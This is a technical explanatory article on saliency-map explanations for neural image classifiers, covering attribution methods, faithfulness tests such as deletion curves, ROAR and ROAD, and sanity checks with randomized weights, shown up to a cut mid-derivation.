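# Unfaithful and biased explanations from black-box image classifiers, and the part played by fragile models

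## What does an explanation of an image classifier claim, and when is it unfaithful or biased?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "pneumonia". Since about 2012, the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This learning doesn't produce a readable explanation of why a particular picture got its label. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide such explanations. Its most familiar explanation for pictures is the saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel or region by its importance to a prediction. A doctor might use one to check whether a diagnosis was based on the lung or on a mark in the corner of the X-ray.

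Most saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the classifier is trained. The resulting heatmap is therefore not guaranteed to match what the classifier did. Checking whether it does requires knowing what the heatmap's values represent, which differs greatly between methods even when their heatmaps look similar.

### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The classifier is a function of that list. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe what was then the standard design, a stack of layers. Each layer runs learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU. The top of the stack yields one raw score per class, the logit, written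 $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and picture $x$. A last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Explanations often target a class's logit rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave the reason that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A pixel that greatly lowers the "dog" logit makes "cat" more probable without adding anything to the "cat" logit.

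Why call such a function a black box, when anyone with the file can print out every number in it? Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point to two sources of opacity. The parameters are too many for a person to hold in mind, and taken one at a time they have no meaning. So the computation is open to inspection and the reasons still have to be inferred. (Papers in this field also use "black-box" for an explanation method that needs only the classifier's outputs. That is a fact about the method's access, and a classifier can be just as hard to read when the method has full access.)

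### Scores from gradients

Simonyan and colleagues began from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight is a natural measure of a pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one picture it behaves almost as if it were, and the local weights are the input gradient:

$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the class score changes with small changes in pixel value $i$. For their map, they took the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels at each pixel. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$, to estimate the pixel's contribution to the score rather than the score's sensitivity to it.

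Both look only at the picture as it stands. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which compares the picture with a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black one. The method brightens the baseline step by step until it becomes the picture, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

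The resulting scores sum exactly to the picture's class score minus the baseline's. In practice, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral.

Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced, makes $n$ copies of the picture, adds random noise $\varepsilon_j$ to each, and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

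They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the brightness range worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little. They judged this by eye, and they said they could not rule out that the speckle is accurate and that scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works inside the network instead of at the pixels. The last filtering layer holds a set of coarse grids $A^k$, 14 by 14 in the networks they used, and each grid records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, then combines the grids:

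$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Enlarging the result to the size of the picture gives the soft blobs often seen laid over photographs. The ReLU discards every region that counts against the class.

### Scores from hiding parts of the picture

The other big family of methods hides part of the image and measures how the class score changes. The simplest version is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. The occlusion score of a patch is the class score with the patch visible minus the class score with it hidden.

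Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, which hides many parts at once:

1. Cut the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar colour.
2. Make many versions with a random subset of patches greyed out, and run the classifier on each.
3. Fit a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to versions close to the original.
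4. Report the patches with the largest coefficients.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this value in terms of orderings in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics. All parts of the image start hidden and are revealed one by one in random order. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the classifier's score when that part is revealed, taken over all orders. An exact calculation with $d$ parts needs $2^d$ evaluations, so practical versions rely on sampling.

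RISE is blunter. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the picture by thousands of random masks $M$ and define a pixel's importance as the average class score over the masks that leave it visible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x \odot M)\mid M_i = 1\big]$$

They use the class probability as the score. Their masks are coarse random grids with smoothed edges, because switching single pixels on and off can itself distort a network's output.

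Every method in this family requires choosing whether to make a hidden region grey, black or blurred, or to fill it with plausible content. Choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients involves the same decision. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and two very small classifiers are enough to show why.

### Two classifiers small enough to work by hand

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0) gives a three-pixel picture with values (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.8. Gradient times input gives 1.0, −0.2 and 0, which are the three terms of that sum. Blacking out one pixel at a time gives the same numbers, and so does Integrated Gradients with a black picture as the baseline, so there is no reason to dispute what this classifier relies on. The brightest pixel correctly gets zero because the classifier ignores it.

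Now suppose the score is capped at 1, so that $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and both pixels equal 1. The sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a tiny change to either pixel doesn't change the score, and both gradients are zero. Hiding either pixel alone also leaves the score at 1, because the other pixel is enough to reach the cap. Hiding both lowers the score to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show how explanations fail when a signal saturates.

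Integrated Gradients with a black baseline instead attributes 0.5 to each pixel. As both pixels brighten together from 0, the score rises until each reaches 0.5, then stays at its maximum. The gradient for each pixel is therefore 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, which gives the attribution of 0.5.

The other methods are easy to work out for the same case, with black standing for "hidden":

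| Method | Score of each pixel | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input | 0 | effect of a tiny change |
| SmoothGrad with modest noise | practically 0 | average effect of a tiny change, near this picture |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 | loss from hiding this pixel and nothing else |
| Integrated Gradients from black | 0.5 | share of the rise from black to the picture |
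| SHAP | 0.5 | average gain from revealing the pixel, over both orders |
| LIME | between 0 and 0.5 | slope of a line fitted to partly hidden versions |
| RISE | 1 | average score while the pixel is visible |

LIME's slope is 0.5 if the fit weights all versions equally, and it shrinks towards 0 as the fit more strongly favours versions close to the original. In a RISE map, only the differences between pixels are informative, because even a pixel that the classifier ignores can get a high score. Suppose the picture had a third pixel of this kind, and each mask showed each pixel with probability one half. The third pixel would score 0.75, because three masks in four leave at least one of the useful pixels visible.

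Even a single method can give several explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a product of two pixels, $f = x_1 x_2$, at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if the baseline is black. It gives all the credit to the second pixel if the baseline is (1, 0), because only that pixel changes between the baseline and the input.

These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. "What the classifier relies on" can mean what its score is currently sensitive to, what it could not do without, or what raised the score above that of an empty image. The three are the same for a linear classifier with a black image as the baseline. They differ when signals saturate or interact, as happens throughout a deep network.

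### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier actually relies on. The capped sum shows that a classifier can rely on a pixel in more than one sense. The zero gradients are an accurate measure of local sensitivity, but they mislead a reader who takes them to mean that neither pixel mattered. An engineer would be equally wrong to read the 0.5 from Integrated Gradients as meaning that deleting the pixel would halve the score. Some unfaithfulness therefore arises when a reader takes a correct number to measure something it doesn't, and some comes from the calculation itself. LIME's straight line, for example, may fit badly, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the picture, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

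An explanation simple enough for a person to understand also cannot be completely faithful, since only the full network describes itself completely. Ribeiro and colleagues settle for local faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the classifier's behaviour on images similar to the one being explained. More recent work, such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), follows the language researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

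Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. People easily mistake it for faithfulness because they hope to see a heatmap on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. A faithful map would highlight the grass, and a test that compared the map with a hand-drawn box around the cow would give it a low score. *CAuSE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining picture-and-text classifiers in words, includes a case where it would be tempting to prefer the more plausible explanation. A rival explainer produced sentences closer to the human reference explanations, but the less plausible output from CAuSE suggested that the classifier was reacting to the picture being black and white, not to the black clouds in it.

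Improving a classifier does not necessarily make its explanations more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training classifiers to use the intended evidence, in a controlled setting with a planted shortcut. One method could make a classifier more robust to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the foreground object, while the measured fidelity of its explanations fell. The paper also cautions that a high fidelity score shows only that an explanation tracks the evidence the classifier uses, not that the classifier uses the right evidence.

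Explanation stability is how little the explanation changes when the picture changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. In Sarpong and Commey's stricter version, the distance between two pictures' explanations is never more than $L$ times the distance between the pictures, for some fixed number $L$. Stability can conflict with faithfulness. At (0.51, 0.50), both gradients of the capped sum are 0. Darkening each pixel by 0.01 raises both gradients to 1, although the score falls only from 1 to 0.99. The gradient map is unstable there, but it correctly shows local sensitivity. A method that returned the same central blob for every picture would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation.

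For a real network, there is usually no known correct explanation to check other explanations against, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem. Researchers instead rely on indirect numerical tests, such as deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how the score changes. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every such test they could think of failed to separate faults in the classifier from faults in the explanation method and oddities caused by altering the picture. This is the main obstacle to saying how much of a bad heatmap comes from the classifier.

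### Bias in the explanation and bias in the classifier

In this literature "bias" has two meanings that call for opposite reactions. One is explanation bias, a systematic error of the explanation in one direction. Unlike random noise, it does not go away with more samples. Smilkov and colleagues give an example with gradient times input. If black has the value 0, the product is 0 for every black pixel, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same defect, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes at those pixels. When a picture contains the same evidence twice, saturation makes gradients and single-patch occlusion tend to underrate it. Other errors arise because a method's format cannot express the reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier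 that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of visible and hidden patches can explain, because the tone covers the whole picture.

The other meaning concerns the classifier. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that people don't want the classifier to use, and a good explanation should expose it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 image-search results for each. It classified 82 percent of new test pictures correctly. Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent on a more balanced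 test set.

The heatmaps gave the team a clue but were not enough on their own. A highlighted face shows where the network's evidence lies, but not whether that evidence is gender, a surgical cap or a facial expression. The team needed the pattern of mistakes and the retraining to work that out. The episode also shows why bias in a classifier and bias in an explanation need separate names, since here the classifier was biased but the explanation, as far as anyone can tell, was not. If someone had adjusted the explanation method until it highlighted stethoscopes, the map would have looked better but the classifier's shortcut would have stayed hidden.

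### Robust and fragile classifiers

A classifier can itself be fragile, also in two ways. Robustness to adversarial perturbations concerns the worst case. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$, often too small to see, computed to make the classifier fail. A classifier is robust at picture $x$ within a limit $\epsilon$ if its label stays the same for every $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$. Adversarial training aims for this by training on pictures altered, within the limit, to raise the error as much as possible. Researchers call the result a robust classifier, and they call an ordinarily trained one a standard classifier.

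Robustness to ordinary image damage, such as blur, sensor noise, fog or heavy compression, is usually measured as the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after damage of a given type and strength. A classifier can do well on this measure and poorly on robustness to changes designed to fool it, or the reverse.

Both are properties of the label, whereas explanation stability is a property of the heatmap, and either the label or the heatmap can change without the other. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered pictures almost invisibly so that the heatmap changed completely while the network's output barely moved. In roughly the reverse case, Selvaraju and colleagues had altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a standard network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99 percent confidence.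 The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals.

They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But by then the network gave "boxer" a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup>, so it is at least as natural to say that a map of the evidence for "boxer" explains a prediction the network was no longer making. The map looks right and stayed steady under attack, but a user could not learn from it why the network classified the image as an airliner.

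## How can anyone test whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers have no true list of the pixels that decided a classification, so they test heatmaps indirectly. If a heatmap ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should hurt the classifier's performance more than removing others. Most numerical tests of faithfulness are variations on this idea. They differ in what replaces the removed pixels, whether researchers can retrain the network, and how they score the damage. Each of these choices can change which explanation method scores best.

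### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced RISE, also gave the test its most common form. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of the map, most important first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\int_0^1 P_c\big(x \text{ without its top-ranked fraction } f\big)\, df$$

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test instead starts from an empty picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

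Here is a deletion test with invented numbers, for a picture that a classifier labels "goldfish" with probability 0.90:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

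Each area comes from averaging neighbouring values and multiplying by the step width of 0.2. Removing pixels in map B's order lowers the probability no more overall than removing them at random, even though the probability drops to 0.15 once 60 percent of the pixels have gone. The area also doesn't show that map B does worse than chance over the first fifth of the pixels, the ones a reader of a heatmap looks at, and catches up only later.

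Deletion and insertion can give very different results for the same map even when both tests work as intended. In the capped-sum example, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both pixels at 1, suppose we add a third pixel that the classifier ignores, and a map ranks the pixels 1, 3, 2. Inserting pixel 1 into a black picture raises the score straight to its maximum, so no order could do better on insertion. In the deletion test, the score stays at 1 after we remove pixels 1 and 3 and falls only when we remove pixel 2, so no order could do worse. The results differ because insertion measures how few pixels are enough to produce the score, while deletion measures how soon the score falls as pixels are removed.

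On real pictures, the two tests also favour maps of different shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps score better on insertion, because they bring in useful secondary evidence, and that sharper maps score better on deletion. The paper gives this as the reason RISE led its insertion results while its own method led on deletion. It argues for deletion because deletion starts from the real picture, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary black one. That argument is fair for the early part of the curve, but deletion ends with the same black picture that insertion starts from.

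### Remove and retrain

A photograph with many pixels replaced looks unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so the classifier's confidence may fall sharply for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a common network of filtering layers, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 76.68 percent of intact pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

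Their answer was a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, five times over, and measure its accuracy on altered test pictures.
4. Compare the result with two rankings that ignore the classifier, a random one and a simple edge detector.

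A ranking of features scores better the further accuracy falls when the top-ranked features are removed. A test of this procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, the model's accuracy dropped quickly even while only useless features were being removed, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held steady until three quarters of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

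In 2018 tests on photographs, three methods then in common use did worse than a random ranking of pixels on all three collections and at every level of removal. These were input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals on their way back through the network). SmoothGrad also failed to beat random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and another, VarGrad, that takes their variance. Squaring a single map, without averaging, lifted the basic methods slightly above random. Squaring ranks pixels with large negative scores as high as those with large positive ones, so some of the failure came from how the test turned signed scores into a ranking.

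Hooker and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection, that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explains. They reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original model didn't use those pixels or the same information exists elsewhere in the picture.

The second half of that reply concedes a good deal. With the network that recognises cows by the grass, ROAR would remove the grass, and the new network would learn to recognise the cow. Accuracy would barely move, and the faithful map would get a bad mark. ROAR is better suited to measuring where the data hold information about the label than to measuring which of that information one particular classifier uses. (DiffROAR, a later variant that compares networks retrained on top-ranked and on bottom-ranked pixels,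 shares this limit.)

### Leaks through the shape of the holes

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another fault in ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, the test greys it out, and the new network learns to answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a poor score.

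They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the picture after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if the filled picture hides the mask, but a flat grey fill leaves the mask visible, so the third term drops to zero and the mask's shape still contributes to the accuracy. This effect was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where a network that saw only the masks reached almost 80 percent accuracy, against 85 percent for a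 network that saw the full pictures.

Their replacement, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each hole so that it is hard to spot. Every missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together.

Rong and colleagues compared two removal orders, most important first and least important first, which should rank explanation methods the same way. With grey filling, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. With the new filling, it was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining were also similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so they dropped the retraining. This cut the time for one method from about 65 minutes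 to 33 seconds. It also means that the test uses the original classifier, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

The new filling also changed how the methods ranked. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients tested on CIFAR-10 with ROAR's removal order, the SmoothGrad version came last with grey filling and first with the new filling. The squared and variance versions, the kind that had won in 2018, took the last two places with the new filling. Hooker and colleagues' point that a heatmap should be compared with a random ranking has held up better than their ranking of particular methods.

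ROAD has not solved the problem either. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which used ROAD to compare nine methods on satellite pictures of burn scars, describes it as reducing some artefacts of removal but not every effect of unfamiliar input. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that both ROAR and ROAD tend to give blurry maps better scores. They smoothed finished heatmaps without using the classifier or the picture. Smoothing cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

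The tests may still be sound, because a speckled map may hold information that a pixel-by-pixel ranking wastes and that smoothing could make easier to use. But compact holes also lower accuracy more than scattered ones, wherever they fall. Song and colleagues showed this with two kinds of removal that used no information about the classifier. When they removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, the retrained network still reached 71 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent when they removed half as one random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that win may have come from the shape of the holes.

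### The filling and the network change the ranking

Two studies from 2026 kept the heatmaps fixed and varied how they hid parts of the image. Both used transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and pass information between them with learned weights called attention. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested seven families of heatmap on 116 scans. They hid patches by filling them with an extreme black value, an extreme white value or the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which removes the patch from the network's computation.

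With black filling, the deletion area was almost the same for a random order (0.355) and Grad-CAM (0.347). With attention masking, it was 0.512 for a random order and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored slightly worse than random with black filling and clearly better with attention masking. This is most likely because an extreme black patch disrupts the network wherever it lies, so every order looks equally destructive. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the two best methods, Grad-CAM and one based on attention, swapped ranks depending on the filling. Their confidence intervals overlap, however, so this finding is less firm than the disappearance of the gap to random with black filling.

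They identified a second problem. Some heatmaps explain one particular class, while others, such as plain attention maps, are the same for every class. Comparing them directly gives the first kind an advantage that has little to do with how faithfully it explains the network. When they averaged Grad-CAM over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the plain attention maps at about 0.41. The study covers one task and one network, which was right only 57 percent of the time. A weak classifier can still have a faithful explanation, but nobody knows whether the ranking would be the same with a stronger classifier.

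An industrial study found larger reversals. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. For each they chose the heatmap method that seemed to suit it. Three got Grad-CAM. The fourth, a transformer called ViT-Tiny, got Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers to trace how much each patch feeds into the prediction. They then ran the deletion test twice, once setting pixels to zero and once blurring them:

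| Network and heatmap | Deletion area, zero filling | Deletion area, blur filling |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Lower is better, so ViT-Tiny falls from a clear first place to third, almost level with last place. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the right filling for this task because zero already means "background" on a wafer map, while blurring a compact defect leaves some of it visible. That is reasonable for wafers but doesn't help in choosing a filling for photographs. The zero-filling test also compared Grad-CAM with a random order. Grad-CAM's area was only slightly better than random on the ResNet (0.486 against 0.498) and worse than random on DenseNet121 (0.544 against 0.508).

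To find out whether the networks or the heatmap methods were responsible for the gap, Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four networks. The deletion areas then fell to between 0.091 and 0.130, so most of the difference had come from the heatmap methods. RISE does have an advantage in this test, since it builds its maps by blanking out parts of the picture, as the test does. Even so, on a second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks, with areas as high as 0.938. A blanked-out patch on a metal part may itself look like a defect, in which case removing the real defect would hardly lower the score. This second experiment can't isolate the cause, because it used a single training run per network and the networks had already learned from other photographs.

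### Different scores, different winners

Even with the filling fixed, different metrics can favour different methods. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods under nine metrics on three photograph collections and two networks, always filling holes with the average colour of the training pictures. Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient and ignoring its sign improved the plain gradient map's insertion area from 0.244 to 0.346 but worsened its deletion area from 0.254 to 0.280. Gradient times input had the best rank correlation between a group of pixels' scores and the drop in output from hiding them, but most of the other methods beat it on insertion.

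Their own method, which averages Integrated Gradients over 16 random-noise baselines instead of using a single black one, came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. Agreement across so many metrics is better evidence than one good deletion score, but several of them replace pixels with the same average colour, so they would share any fault this causes. Averaging also produces smoother maps, which score better on some removal tests.

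A score can also fail to distinguish between methods. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs and eight networks (one built from filtering layers and seven types of transformer). One of their metrics, faithfulness correlation, hides small random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the classifier's output matches the sum of the heatmap's scores for those pixels. Every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores of individual pictures varied by about 0.23 around their average. A statistical test for any difference between methods gave p = 0.57, so the results are consistent with all the methods being equally faithful.

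It would be rash to conclude that they are, because the test was limited. It hid only 224 features at a time, the software's default, in pictures of about 50,000 pixels, and repeated this 20 times per picture instead of the default 100. The team had also removed the signs from all heatmaps beforehand, so a pixel that counts against the class was treated as if it counted in favour, which could weaken the correlation the metric measures. In Kavak and Wachinger's study, the same type of metric ranged from about −0.01 to 0.21, and the top score was high enough to set their own method apart. Nishankar and colleagues limit their claim to the settings they used. A second metric, which hides pixels in order of importance, gave Grad-CAM 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on one of the transformers, so a good result on one network does not guarantee a good result on another.

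### Why overlap with the object is a different test

Localisation scores compare the heatmap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, without hiding any of the image. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if the pixel with the highest value falls inside the box. Other versions measure how much of the heat lies within the outline. These scores are easy to compute and understand, but they measure plausibility, because a person decides where the evidence should be. A faithful map of the cow classifier would fail these tests because its heat is on the grass.

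It is also easy to score well on the pointing game. In the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes were so large and central that a random point landed inside 61 percent of the time. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks, but only 51 to 60 percent of its heat lay within the object's exact outline. No method they measured this way exceeded 60 percent on any network. They also used the pointing game to reach their main conclusion, that the ranking of methods carries over only weakly from one network to another (the average rank correlation was 0.35). This is good evidence that heatmaps look different on different networks, but much weaker evidence about which of them are faithful.

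Jia and colleagues could run both kinds of test on the same maps because their photographs of manufactured objects came with outlines of the real defects. ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped best with the defects, at 0.244 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but had the worst deletion area of the four networks' own methods, 0.770. The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps had the best deletion area, 0.413, but an overlap of only 0.133. An inspector looking for the scratch would therefore choose a different heatmap from an auditor who wants to know why the network rejected the part. The deletion figures don't settle which maps are faithful, because they vary so much with how the deleted pixels are filled in, but they at least depend on what the classifier does when its input changes.

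Overlap is more informative when the experimenter controls where the evidence is, as in the artificial BlockMNIST images, where one part of each image carries no information about the label. With ordinary photographs, a map can score well on overlap while having almost no connection to the prediction. Kavak and Wachinger included Guided Backprop and an older, related method, Deconvolution, as checks. On ResNet-50, the map's highest pixel fell inside the object's outline 84 percent of the time for Guided Backprop and 78 percent for Deconvolution. They then compared each map with one for a different, randomly chosen class. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.98 for Guided Backprop and 0.9999 for Deconvolution. Both methods were tracing the object's contours and would have produced nearly the same map for any label. Replacing the network's learned weights with random ones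 can also expose such maps.

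## Can an explanation method fail whatever the classifier does?

It is hard to tell a bad heatmap from a bad classifier with removal tests, but some faults are easier to assign. The explanation method is at fault, however good or bad the classifier is, if a heatmap stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, or if it highlights a region the network has no access to. Several research groups have deliberately set up such cases.

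### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and recomputed the heatmaps. Randomising the weights ruins a network's predictions, so a map that explains those predictions should change. In the main version, they started at the output layer and worked back towards the input until they had replaced all the learned weights. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. They tested Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

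The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, barely changed at any stage. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. One example used a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. For the X-ray tested, Guided Backprop gave virtually the same map for the trained network as for one with completely random weights.

In heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and similarity measures that ignore the sign of the scores stayed high. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still resembles the picture. A person who sees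 only unsigned heatmaps could easily mistake the randomized network for the trained one.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. On new pictures these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence. An edge detector, which needs no classifier, produces pictures very similar to Guided Backprop's.

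### Why some methods redraw the picture

That similarity follows from how Guided Backprop works. An ordinary gradient is computed backwards from the class score to the pixels, and at each ReLU the signal is kept only where the ReLU's input was positive. Guided Backprop also sets every negative value in the backward signal to zero. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what this extra step does in a network with one layer of $N$ random filters and random output weights.

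Let $y$ be a small patch of the picture, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_i$ the weight that connects this filter's response at the patch to the class score. Apart from a scaling factor, the patch contributes this to the map:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

The last factor is 1 for filters that respond to the patch and 0 for the rest. For the ordinary gradient, $h(V) = V$. For Guided Backprop, $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$. The filters that respond to $y$ all point partly in the direction of $y$, and their other components cancel out, so their average is a multiple of the patch itself. If all weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, the sum approaches

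$$0 \quad \text{(gradient)}, \qquad \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert} \quad \text{(Guided Backprop)}$$

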